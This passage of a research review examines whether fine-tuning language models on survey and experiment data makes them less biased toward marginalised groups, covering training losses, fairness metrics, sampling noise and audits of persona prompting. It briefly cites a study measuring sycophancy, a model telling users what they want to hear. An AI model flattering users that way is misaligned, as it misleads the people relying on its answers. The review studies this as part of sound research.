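# Does fine-tuning language models on social-science data reduce bias and improve the representation of marginalised groups?

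## The claim and the background it needs

Survey fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on people's answers in surveys or social-science experiments. Researchers took it up mainly as a forecasting tool, because a model that predicts how people will respond could help them pilot a questionnaire or screen a hypothesis before paying for the real study. They have since come to hope that training on answers from many different groups will make a model both more accurate and less biased. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) write in *AlignSurvey* that "socially grounded alignment enhances both performance and fairness" and helps to recover signals from marginalised groups. The best-known figure comes from *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which reports that fine-tuning narrowed by 10.6% the gap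 in prediction error between the demographic subgroups predicted most and least accurately.

Language models learn mostly from internet text, whose writers are not a representative sample of any population. Lin and colleagues argue that general-purpose models therefore tend to reflect the views of digitally active, well-educated users and underrepresent rural, low-income and elderly people. Pollsters, by contrast, try to survey a representative sample, and they record who gave each answer.

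### How a model learns from answers

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. The result, called a base model, does little besides continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave a base model the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush's name, then with unrelated text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3, a model that had been trained further, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

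Fine-tuning is further training of this sort, on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Survey researchers mostly work with models whose weights are public, such as Llama and Qwen. Many freeze the original weights and train only a small set of added ones, which takes far less computing power.

A training example from survey or experiment data has a simple form. Here is one from SocSci210, the collection of experiment responses that Kolluri and colleagues assembled:

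| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Respondent profile | Age 20, Black, male |
| Question | How willing he would be, from 1 to 7, to have a partner from the opposite political party |
| Recorded answer | 6 |

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the profile and the question become the prompt, and training raises the probability that the model gives the recorded answer. It does this by minimising the average loss, where the loss for each answer is −log p(answer | prompt) and is large when the model gave that answer a low probability. People with identical profiles often disagree, so the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs, and higher when the model is certain of one answer.

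Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on pairs of answers. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate "reward model" on ranked comparisons and then trains the language model to score well with it. DPO skips the reward model, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the following loss for a prompt x, a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l:

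loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) − log( π(l|x) / π₀(l|x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, β sets how closely training keeps the model to that copy, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour w over l more strongly than the frozen copy does. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly count for more. The formula contains no target frequency, so an answer's frequency among real people affects training only through how often it is the preferred answer in a pair.

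Survey respondents do not rank pairs of answers, so researchers have to construct the pairs, and their methods differ. Kolluri and colleagues treat one person's real answer as preferred and, as rejected, a different answer that someone with another profile gave to the same question under the same experimental condition. For the young man above, a pair might prefer his 6 to a 4 from a 31-year-old white woman. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) works with whole groups. It uses an AI model to rewrite each survey item as chat text, then treats a reply arguing for the group's most common answer as preferred and a reply for any other option as rejected. If 60% of a group choose one option and 40% choose another, the minority's opinion can appear in that group's training data only in rejected replies.

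A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a person or group with stated characteristics, and it requires no training. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) compares three formats: a question about the person with its answer filled in, a first-person line such as "I currently reside in the South", and an instruction to answer as if one lived there. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) uses descriptions of about 60 words. One describes a 68-year-old Roman Catholic man from Australia who is strongly traditional, trusts strangers and is moderately active in community life.

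Suh and colleagues distinguish prompting, which changes what information the model receives, from fine-tuning, which changes how the model uses it. Survey fine-tuning usually combines the two, because the training examples begin with a persona prompt. The model learns how to answer when told to speak as a certain sort of person, but somebody who asks an assistant for help with a cover letter gives no such instruction.

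### The kinds of social-science data

Opinion polls show how answers are distributed within whole groups. Suh and colleagues built a dataset called SubPOP from 3,362 poll questions, most from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and the rest from the General Social Survey, another long-running American survey. They trained models on the answers of 22 groups. One question is about how likely a woman is to lose a job or promotion to a man who is no better qualified. The training target is the share of a group, such as Southerners, that chose each option from "very likely" to "very unlikely", with refusals as a separate category. Training moves the model's probability for each option towards that share. Data of this kind show how much the members of a group disagree, though not how any individual answered.

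Experiments provide individual responses, and SocSci210 contains 2.9 million of them, from 400,491 participants in 210 US studies. Participants in an experiment typically see different material before they answer, such as different headlines, so each record also includes which version the person saw. A model can therefore learn how a message affects people's views as well as what those views are.

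To compare countries, researchers use the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of values and beliefs. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* lists 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories for the seventh WVS wave, and an eighth began in January 2024. Researchers have made quite different training data from the survey. Ziaei keeps individual answers from twelve countries. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, sort the 2,012 respondents from Singapore into subgroups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, and keep only each subgroup's most common answer to each question. They tell the model that it is a typical Singaporean who is, for example, Chinese and Buddhist, and ask it to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable homosexuality is. The answer counted as correct is 5, and the answers of any Chinese Buddhists who responded differently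 are left out. Combinations of ethnicity and religion such as this one are reserved for testing, but the training examples have the same form.

The remaining kind of data is recruited people's ratings of a model's outputs. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) fine-tunes models on balanced subsets of such ratings from different demographic groups, then scores the models' replies for toxicity and emotional awareness. Training on these ratings may not have the same effect as training on poll responses, because raters judge what a model should write, while poll respondents report their views about the world.

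Some projects train on more than one kind of data. Lin and colleagues first use 44,021 interview dialogues combined with 411,174 survey records from the United States, Europe and China, then train further on their own interviews and questionnaires.

### Three meanings of "less biased"

Researchers who say that training made a model less biased may be referring to equal accuracy, which means that the model predicts every group's answers about equally well. A sociologist who pilots a questionnaire on a simulated population needs this, because a model that predicts young city-dwellers well and elderly villagers badly will mislead her about the villagers. Researchers usually measure disparity, which is either the difference in error between the subgroups predicted best and worst or the variation in error across all subgroups. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues,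 2023) calls the general idea group fairness, which requires some chosen measure of outcomes to be roughly equal across groups.

Others focus on variety within a group. Flattening means portraying a varied group as if its members all held one view, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by a stereotype. Ziaei measures it by spread retention, which is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers. A value of 1 means the two spreads match, and 0 means the model gave the same answer for everyone.

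Outside this research, most people who worry about a biased assistant are concerned with whether it treats people fairly in ordinary use. Gallegos and colleagues define social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural differences in power. They divide the resulting harms into representational harms, such as slurs, stereotypes and poor performance on a dialect, and allocational harms, where a group loses out on jobs, care or other resources. Their examples include a chatbot that replies "I'm sorry to hear that" when a user mentions being an autistic dad, and a résumé-screening tool that reproduces past inequities in hiring.

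A gain in one of these does not imply a gain in another. Suppose that in each of two subgroups of 100 people, 60 agree with a statement and the other 40 are spread over the remaining options. A model that answers "agree" for everybody is right 60% of the time in each subgroup, so its accuracy is equal across the two, but its answers have no variety. Conversely, if a model shifts every answer from one subgroup a point up the scale, the spread is unchanged but the error for that subgroup rises sharply.

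Predicting people differs even more from treating them fairly, because the two can require opposite behaviour. The possible fairness criteria that Gallegos and colleagues list include invariance, under which a model's output stays the same when one social group replaces another in the input, and replicated distributions, under which the model's associations with a group match those in a reference dataset. A résumé screener should satisfy invariance, but a simulated survey respondent has to meet something like the second criterion, because its answers are supposed to change with the persona. Survey answers also record any prejudices the respondents held, so a model that reproduces the answers faithfully reproduces those prejudices too. That may be what a student of public opinion wants, but it isn't a reason to use the model as an assistant.

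Different studies therefore address different meanings. Most survey fine-tuning experiments test prediction, and they show whether a model is equally accurate across subgroups when the researchers report the error for each one. Only those that compare whole distributions or standard deviations can detect flattening. Tan and colleagues, for example, score the model against each subgroup's most common answer, so their design cannot detect lost variety. Evidence about fair treatment has to come from tests of how an assistant behaves after the training. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* includes such a test. It measures how well a model matches a group's opinions and, separately, any change in sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

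### Who counts as marginalised

A marginalised group is one with less power or voice in a society. *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models* (Davies, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) draws on a tradition in social science that traces marginalisation to systems of power. In these systems, governments, companies and social norms distribute privilege through the combined effects of race, class and gender. On this view, a group's size is a poor guide to whether it is marginalised. Women are 54.6% of respondents in the Pew poll that Suh and colleagues use to show the size of their groups. People with incomes under $30,000 (21.3%) and people with incomes of $100,000 or more (21.8%) are nearly equal in number but very different in standing. Place also matters. People of Chinese descent are a majority in Singapore but a small minority in the United States.

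Survey categories capture marginalised groups only roughly. SubPOP's 22 groups include two genders and four categories of race or ethnicity, but none for disability or sexual orientation. SocSci210 lists "disabled" as an employment status, alongside "retired" and "looking for work", so a disabled person with a job probably counts only as an employee. Gallegos and colleagues add that such categories are socially constructed and have contested boundaries, and that a model can achieve parity between broad groups while failing people who belong to several.

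Looking at combinations of traits would help, but the samples soon become too small. Tan and colleagues sensibly guard against noise by accepting a subgroup's answer only if at least 30 people gave one. Their three ethnic and seven religious categories could form 21 combinations, but only eight made it into the dataset. Some of the missing thirteen may hardly exist in Singapore, but others are presumably small communities of the kind that fine-tuning is supposed to help. Researchers still use the categories because, as Gallegos and colleagues point out, nobody can measure a disparity between groups without first sorting people into them.

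## Why it could work, and how a score can mislead

Survey fine-tuning might help every group, and not only the largest, because of a mathematical property of the training loss. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, ten 42-year-old men answer the same question. Five say 0, two say 1 and three say 2. Their profiles don't distinguish them, so the best a model can do is give the three answers probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%. Supervised fine-tuning on the ten answers pushes the model towards those probabilities. Other kinds of training do not, and some common scores favour a model that always answers 1.

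### What each kind of training rewards

Let p(a) be the share of people with a given profile who choose answer a, and π(a) the probability that the model gives to it. The average loss in supervised fine-tuning, or cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

−Σ p(a) log π(a) = H(p) + KL(p‖π)

The first part, the entropy H(p), measures how much the people disagree, and training cannot change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(a) log( p(a) / π(a) ), which is zero when the model's probabilities equal the true shares and positive otherwise. For the ten men, a model with the true shares has an average loss of 1.03, and a model that gives all three answers equal probability has a loss of 1.10. A model that puts 98% on the answer 0 and 1% on each of the others has a loss of 2.31, because half of the men gave answers to which it assigned only 1%.

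The same holds when the data mix many profiles. A model reaches the lowest possible overall loss by learning P(answer | profile, question), the full distribution of answers for every profile, so fitting a large group well does not require fitting a small one badly. With enough data, a capable enough model and profiles that are informative about people's views, the fit should improve for every group.

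Suh and colleagues directly minimise the KL divergence between a group's answer shares and the model's probabilities, which has the same optimum. They picked this form of the divergence because it heavily penalises a model that gives little probability to an answer many people chose. Before training, the average Wasserstein distance between Llama-2-7B's answers and those of 22 American groups was 0.173. Training on the full shares reduced it to 0.106. They also tried two simpler methods. Training on 100 copies of each question, with the answers assigned in proportion to the shares, reduced the distance to 0.107. Training only on each group's most common answer reduced it about a seventh as much as training on the full shares, to 0.163.

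The poor result from training on the most common answer is expected mathematically. If the training data contains only the answer 0 for the ten men, the model minimises its loss by always predicting 0, so it does not represent the other five men's answers. Tan and colleagues train on targets of this kind and acknowledge that this may silence minority views within a subgroup.

Even with training on individual answers, a model's predictions approach the true distribution only under certain conditions. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) limit the claim to models that go through the data about once. On later passes, a model can memorise each respondent's answer and become far too certain about new people. Kolluri and colleagues train for a single pass, whereas Ziaei allows up to three for supervised fine-tuning and can stop earlier based on a check on held-back data.

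Preference pairs lead somewhere else. Take a yes/no question that 60% of people with some profile answer with yes. If the rejected answer has to differ from the person's own, it can only be the opposite one, so yes is the preferred answer in 60% of the pairs. Setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero then gives

π(yes) / π(no) = π₀(yes) / π₀(no) × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

where π₀ is again the starting model. If β were 1 and the starting model gave yes and no equal probability, the trained model would say yes 60% of the time, as people do. But Ziaei sets β to 0.05, which raises 1.5 to the twentieth power, or about 3,300. A model that reached this optimum would say yes more than 99.9% of the time. Real training stops well before that point, but the pull is towards the majority's answer.

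When a question has more than two options, the optimum also depends on how common each answer is among the other people who supply the rejected answers. Answers that are common in a profile but rare elsewhere gain the most. This should help a model distinguish between individuals but make it worse at reproducing the spread of a group's answers. Consistent with this, Kolluri and colleagues found that DPO was better at predicting individuals and supervised fine-tuning was better at matching distributions.

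Rewarding a model for common answers has a similar flaw. In one reinforcement learning run, Ziaei rewarded each sampled answer according to how often people in that country gave it, with the most common answer earning 1. Under this rule, a model that answered for the ten men in the true proportions would earn 0.76 on average, while one that always answered 0, the most common answer, would earn 1. The reward is calculated from the whole distribution, but a model maximises it by giving only the most common answer.

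Squared error, the usual loss for predicting a single number, favours the average (the conditional mean), which is 0.8 for the ten men. Cross-entropy treats the points on a scale as separate options and does not average them. Ziaei is therefore mistaken in partly attributing the loss of spread in WVS-trained models to cross-entropy pulling them towards the conditional mean. Any loss of spread must have another cause, for example preference training or too many passes through the data.

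Spread can also be lost in how researchers draw answers from a trained model. Ziaei's main tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable answer, so even a perfect model would answer 0 for all ten men. Kolluri and colleagues sample at a "temperature" of 0.6, which sharpens the model's probabilities, turning 50%, 20% and 30% into about 61%, 13% and 26%. Ziaei also sampled from two DPO models at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and recovered almost none of the missing spread, so greedy decoding does not explain the loss in those two models. Ziaei did not repeat the check on the model trained with supervised fine-tuning, where greedy decoding may account for part of the loss.

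### When a model fails to learn a group's label

The theoretical case assumes that the model learns what each profile implies. Suppose that 90% of the people in a dataset belong to a majority that answers yes 70% of the time, and 10% to a minority that answers yes 30% of the time. A model that ignores the group label does best by predicting the pooled share:

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%

This prediction is 4 points off for the majority and 36 points off for the minority. The average error across everybody is only about 7 points, so an overall score would look fairly good.

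The training signal that could correct the mistake is weak. Learning the label perfectly would reduce the average loss by less than 5%, from 0.641 to 0.611. If the minority made up 1% of the data and held the same opinions, the reduction would be about 0.5%. A large model with plenty of data should still learn the label, but a short training run on a small model may end before that happens.

Suh and colleagues counter this by giving every group the same number of training examples, whatever its size in the population. In the example above, equal weights would move the pooled prediction to 50%, which is 20 points off for each group, and learning the label would then reduce the loss by more, about 12%. Other methods give extra weight to the groups on which the model performs worst. No weighting helps a group that the survey never recorded. For example, a model trained on SubPOP can do no better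 for disabled people than the pooled prediction, unless other recorded traits identify them.

A model can also learn a label well even if the label carries little information. Ziaei estimated how much of the variation in WVS answers the 60-word personas could explain by grouping 462,000 records into sets with nearly identical personas. Predicting the exact average answer for each persona would reproduce only 0.31 of the spread in human answers. The figure was 0.08 for the importance of family, on which nearly everyone agrees, and 0.47 for the acceptability of homosexuality. Most disagreement is therefore between people whom the model cannot tell apart, and a model can reproduce it only by sampling from a distribution.

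### Scores for answers and for distributions

In the table below, y is a recorded answer, ŷ is the model's answer, and the length of a scale is its highest value minus its lowest.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Perfect value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of cases in which ŷ equals y | 1 |
| Normalised error | Average size of y − ŷ, divided by the length of the scale | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | At each scale point, take the share of people and the share of model answers at or below it; add up the differences, ignoring signs, and divide by the length of the scale | 0 |
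| Spread retention | Standard deviation of the model's answers, divided by that of the human answers | 1 |

Researchers don't use these names consistently. Kolluri and colleagues define accuracy as 1 minus the normalised error, which gives credit for near misses, and uniform guessing scores 61.2% on their test studies. Ziaei counts only exact matches with each person's answer, while Tan and colleagues count exact matches with a subgroup's most common answer. Ziaei also reports Wasserstein distance in scale points, without the final division, so those figures are not comparable with Suh and colleagues' figures.

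For the ten men, the measures disagree about which model is best:

| Model | Normalised accuracy | Exact matches | Wasserstein distance | Spread retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 1 | 0.60 | 20% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Always answers 0 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Samples from the true distribution | 0.54 | 38% | 0 | 1 |

The model that always answers 1 is wrong by one point for eight of the ten men. Its average error is 0.8 points, or 0.40 of the two-point scale, so its normalised accuracy is 0.60. A model that samples from the true distribution will often draw a 0 for a man who said 2, or the reverse. Its average error is 0.92 points, or 0.46 of the scale, so its normalised accuracy is 0.54. It is the only model that reproduces the men's disagreement, but it has the lowest normalised accuracy.

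Statisticians have long known about this problem. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), Gneiting simulated three people forecasting the daily value of a volatile asset. The first knew the process that generated the data and forecast the true mean, the second always forecast 5, and the third always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the third had the lowest average absolute error, at 0.96 against 0.97 for the first, because the median minimises absolute error and the median of such a lopsided distribution lies well below its mean. Gneiting concluded that a score is meaningful only if it matches the quantity that forecasters are trying to predict. Normalised error is a form of absolute error, so it suits a model meant to give the median answer for each profile, but not one meant to simulate a population.

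The same effect appears in real survey data. On Ziaei's test questions, always giving the most common answer to each question matches 52.6% of responses, about as many as GPT-4o did. Giving the most common answer in each country matches 63.2%, more than any model Ziaei tested, even though everyone in a country gets the same answer to a given question. Models with similar accuracy can also assign very different probabilities to the answers. Sorensen and colleagues asked models to predict people's WVS answers from other answers by the same person. The base version of Gemma, an open model from Google, was right 42.1% of the time, and the version Google had trained to follow instructions was right 40.4% of the time. But the average loss was 1.50 for the base version and 4.10 for the instruction-trained version, which means the instruction-trained version was far too confident in its wrong answers.

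Wasserstein distance can also mislead, because it compares totals without accounting for who gave which answer. If a study had equal numbers of men and women, a model that swapped their answers would have a pooled distance of zero, so researchers also need to calculate the distance within each subgroup. Spread retention doesn't measure where on the scale the answers lie, and random noise can bring it closer to 1, so the two measures work best together.

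### Measuring the gap between groups

Once researchers have an error for every subgroup, they still have to reduce these to a single measure of disparity. The simplest is the highest error minus the lowest, but it depends on only two groups. Tan and colleagues divide this gap by the highest value and call the result the normalised range. They also report the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the group scores divided by their mean, which takes every group into account.

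Kolluri and colleagues use "demographic parity difference" to mean the gap in prediction error, measured by Wasserstein distance, between the best- and worst-predicted subgroups. In most writing on fairness, the term means the difference between groups' rates of favourable outcomes, whether or not the decisions are correct. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tie demographic parity to the selection rate, the share of each group that a model selects for an outcome such as a loan. The 10.6% reduction that Kolluri and colleagues report is in the gap in prediction error, so it isn't evidence that a model would hand out jobs or loans more evenly.

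A gap in error can also shrink while a model becomes more unequal in another sense. Suppose training reduces the errors of two groups as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Error for group A | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Error for group B | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Gap | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Gap as a share of mean error | 40% | 55% |
| Normalised range | 33% | 43% |

The gap between the two groups' errors falls by 10%, and a researcher could truthfully report a reduction in disparity. But group A's error falls by 40% and group B's by only 30%, so group B now has a larger share of the remaining error. The coefficient of variation also rises, because with two groups it equals half the gap divided by the mean error. Something like this happened in SocSci210, where the average distance fell by 28.5% and the gap by only 10.6%, so the gap grew by about a quarter relative to the average distance.

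A relative measure of the gap between groups can rise or fall depending on whether researchers count right or wrong answers. Tan and colleagues report results for 13 combinations of age and ethnicity, averaged over seven open models. Before training, accuracy ranged from 38.1% for Malays aged 35 to 44 to 48.9% for Chinese Singaporeans aged 16 to 24. After training, it ranged from 55.2% to 67.7%. The gap grew from 10.8 points to 12.5, but accuracy rose in every group, so the normalised range (the gap divided by the highest value) fell from 22% to 18%. The same formula applied to the share of wrong answers, which contains the same information, rises from 17% to 28%.

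The pattern is reversed for normalised error. The gap in these subgroups shrank from 0.081 to 0.070, but the normalised range grew from 26% to 33%. Tan and colleagues found the same split in their overall results, where relative disparity fell for accuracy and rose for normalised error. Some of the split comes from how relative disparity is calculated. The gap is divided by accuracy or by error, and when a model improves, accuracy rises and error falls, so an unchanged gap looks smaller relative to accuracy and larger relative to error. Tan and colleagues took the split as a sign that accuracy is too coarse to reveal a growing inequality, which may also be partly right.

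The right measure depends on the use. A pollster deciding whether to trust a simulation of elderly villagers needs the actual error for that group. In the two-group example, that error fell from 0.30 to 0.21, which is a real benefit even though group A gained more. Someone who claims that training distributes its benefits fairly needs to look at relative changes. If a study reports every group's error before and after training, readers can check both.

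### Why small groups look worse than they are

All of these comparisons treat the survey's figures as the truth, but a survey covers only a sample. Suppose a group is evenly split on a yes/no question and a model predicts exactly 50%. With 1,000 respondents from the group, the share saying yes will typically differ from 50% by about 1.3 percentage points, so the model's measured distance will be about 0.013. With only 30, the minimum Tan and colleagues accept, the distance will be about 0.07, even though the model's prediction is exactly right in both cases. This sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many.

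Suh and colleagues estimate the noise for each group by repeatedly resampling its respondents and measuring how far the new samples are from the original. On their main test questions, the average distance was 0.012 for white Americans and 0.089 for Muslims, who made up 0.7% of respondents in one typical poll. After training, Llama-2-7B's distance was 0.097 for white respondents and 0.159 for Muslims. Taken alone, these distances suggest that the model serves Muslims much worse.

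Noise could explain the whole difference between the two groups. It can add at most its own size to a measured distance, so the model's true distance from Muslims' opinions is at least 0.159 − 0.089 = 0.070. The true distance is also at most about 0.159, because noise does not make distances look smaller on average. For white respondents, the range is 0.085 to about 0.097. The model may therefore be much worse at predicting Muslims' opinions than white respondents', or slightly better. Suh and colleagues account for noise by reporting how much of the gap between the untrained model's distance and the noise level was removed by training, which compares groups more fairly than the raw distances do.

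Noise can also make training look less fair than it is. Suppose training halves a model's true error from 0.20 to 0.10 in two groups, but noise adds 0.01 to the larger group's measured error and 0.05 to the smaller group's. The measured errors fall from 0.21 and 0.25 to 0.11 and 0.15. The gap stays at 0.04 but grows from 17% to 31% of the mean error, even though both groups benefited equally.

Lum and colleagues show that the problem affects every common measure of disparity. For the variance of scores across groups they derive a simple formula:

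expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

Sampling variance is never negative, so it makes the measured disparity too high on average. In one simulation, a model has an 80% chance of being right about each person in 100 groups of 50 people. There is no true disparity between the groups, but chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points. The error grows as researchers divide the same sample into more groups, so a study of age combined with religion will tend to show more inequality than a study of age alone.

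Subtracting the average sampling variance corrects a single estimate. Uncertainty intervals need a further correction because many researchers produce them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the original one, and this adds sampling noise a second time. In the simulation with no disparity, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value in none of 1,000 runs. After Lum and colleagues corrected for both sources of noise, the intervals contained it in 99.7% of runs. They then applied the method to a model that uses census records to predict who earns over $50,000 a year. The uncorrected analysis pointed to a clear disparity between racial groups in how many high earners the model identified, but the corrected analysis could not rule out that there was no disparity.

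Measuring bias by a subgroup's most common answer has the same difficulty. Tan and colleagues found almost no relationship between a subgroup's size and the margin by which its most common answer leads. But a given margin is much less reliable in a small subgroup. A lead of 5 percentage points is 25 people in a subgroup of 500 but only one or two in a subgroup of 30, where a slightly different sample could easily change which answer counts as correct.

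Sampling error can make bias scores unreliable for very small groups. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) examines audits in which people's race is uncertain, using simulated samples where about 55% of people are non-Hispanic white and groups such as American Indians and Alaska Natives often make up less than 1%. It concludes that for groups this small, sampling error will probably outweigh the bias from getting people's race wrong. Researchers often leave such groups out, which makes the statistics more stable. But as Lum and colleagues point out, this may further marginalise already marginalised people, because nobody then checks how well the model works for them.

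## Audits of released models before any survey training

An audit compares a released model's answers with those of real people, without training the model further. It can show which groups the model represents poorly, and so provide a baseline for survey fine-tuning, but it cannot predict the effect of that training because a poorly represented group might gain the most from new data or the least.

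### Whose views models match by default

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 Pew questions with those of 60 American demographic groups. On most topics, the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. Every model's answers were a poor match for those of people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared an Anthropic model's answers with those of people in different countries, using 2,556 questions from Pew's global surveys and the WVS. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. They stayed closer to American opinion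 than to Russian opinion even when the questions were in Russian.

Models now also rate text in place of human raters, so audits have tested whose ratings they match. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models on 7,210 tweets, Reddit comments and workplace emails, which 971 people had rated on five-point scales for intimacy, offensiveness or politeness. It scored the match between a model and a group as 1 minus the Wasserstein distance. When the prompt contained no demographic information, base models matched white raters better than Black raters by 0.089 on average, and instruction-trained models by 0.047. The 0.089 gap is equivalent to moving more than a third of a model's probability one point further along the scale. The models also matched college-educated raters better than those with a high-school education, but matched men and women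 about equally well. An earlier audit, *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023), had found most models closer to women's ratings of politeness than to men's.

Part of the racial gap is probably noise. Each text had only about six ratings, so the distribution of Black raters' judgements on one comment may come from one or two people. When Occhipinti and colleagues adjusted for the number of raters, the gaps shrank, although the groups stayed in the same order for the instruction-trained models and most of the base models. They also dropped non-binary and Hispanic raters because there were too few, so the audit provides no evidence about either group.

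Age and income also matter, though the evidence is thinner. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, found that 11 models agreed more with younger and higher-income people about social norms, but the study had only 100 human annotators.

### When the prompt names a group

The easiest remedy is a persona prompt, but it can make a model overstate how common a view is within a group. Durmus and colleagues asked a model about sex between unmarried adults, which about 31% of Russians call morally unacceptable. The model chose that answer 0.8% of the time by default, and 73.9% of the time when the prompt asked how someone from Russia would respond. It gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, though 42.1% of Russians choose it.

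Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested whether models prompted to answer as a member of a group resemble actual members or outsiders imagining what members would say. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as a member of a group they did not belong to, such as a white person answering as a Black person. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models answered the same questions under persona prompts, with 100 responses per group from each source. All answers were free text, and the researchers compared them on six measures of wording and meaning.

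On the question of what it is like to belong to the group in American society, each identity had 24 comparisons (four models on six measures). The models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of them for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Two political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity, and the counts were 15 for white people, 27 for people with impaired vision and 32 for non-binary people. Counts on these questions were also high for women (26) and Generation Z (27). The comparisons reuse the same responses, so they are not independent tests, but they show that the result doesn't depend on one choice of measure. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

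Wang and colleagues trace the problem to web text, which rarely records who wrote it. When a text does mention an identity, the writer is often from outside that group. White people, for instance, seldom mention their own race, which explains why the misportrayal affects a dominant group as well as marginalised ones. Wang and colleagues argue, though, that it does more harm to people whom others have long spoken for, such as disabled people. In a test that supports the web-text explanation, they replaced the label "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, and in most cases the answers moved closer to those of Black participants.

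If the explanation is right, it's a good argument for survey fine-tuning, because survey data pair each person's profile with that person's own answer. Wang and colleagues say their claims don't cover training on such data.

They also found that all four models flattened groups, giving less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. When they sorted the responses to each question into five categories, 100 responses from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three. Answers from the non-binary persona often focused on other people ignoring the persona's pronouns, while one real participant described using both "he" and "they". Raising GPT-4's sampling temperature made it incoherent before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. Flattening may also be worse for some groups than others. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models and found that the self-descriptions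 of Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas were less varied than those of other ethnic groups.

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to cross-entropy, which they say rewards a model for producing the most likely output. But a model minimises cross-entropy by giving each output a probability equal to its true share, so later stages of training are a more plausible cause.

Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal on rating tasks, but they used only a few short texts. Occhipinti and colleagues used thousands and found harm. Adding a profile to the prompt had almost no average effect on the instruction-trained models, because gains for some groups cancelled losses for others. Profiles moved the models closer to white raters and men, and further from Black raters, Asian raters and women. The losses were largest for offensiveness, where the match fell by 0.074 for Black raters, 0.035 for both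 Asian raters and women, and 0.087 for Black women. Sparse ratings are less of a concern here because predictions with and without a profile are compared with the same human ratings.

Occhipinti and colleagues summarise this as helping majority groups and harming minorities. That fits the results for race and gender but not for education, where the match improved for people with at most a high-school education and worsened for people with graduate degrees.

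The changes in the models' ratings suggest stereotyping. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, while giving the instruction-trained models the profile of a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet giving the models the profile of a woman raised their ratings by 0.039.

Other models hardly react to a profile. When Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, replaced the entire identity in prompts to Mistral-7B, the predicted answers moved by less than 2% of their error. Yet one component inside the model arranged demographic groups much as Pew's data do, though the match was weak for combinations of race and religion. A simple predictor trained on that component came 21–31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers. Survey training might therefore partly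 teach a model to use information it already has. But the predictor recovered almost nothing about how groups ranked on individual questions, so much of its gain probably came from a better general fit.

### Predicting individuals in Chile and the United States

*Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro, 2025) examined whose survey answers models predict correctly. The researchers gave several models the demographic and political profiles of people in a 2020 American election survey and a 2022 Chilean poll, and asked how each person had voted in a presidential election and what they thought about abortion. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

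| Model | US vote | Chilean vote | US abortion view | Chilean abortion view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-13b | 88 | 69 | 61 | 52 |
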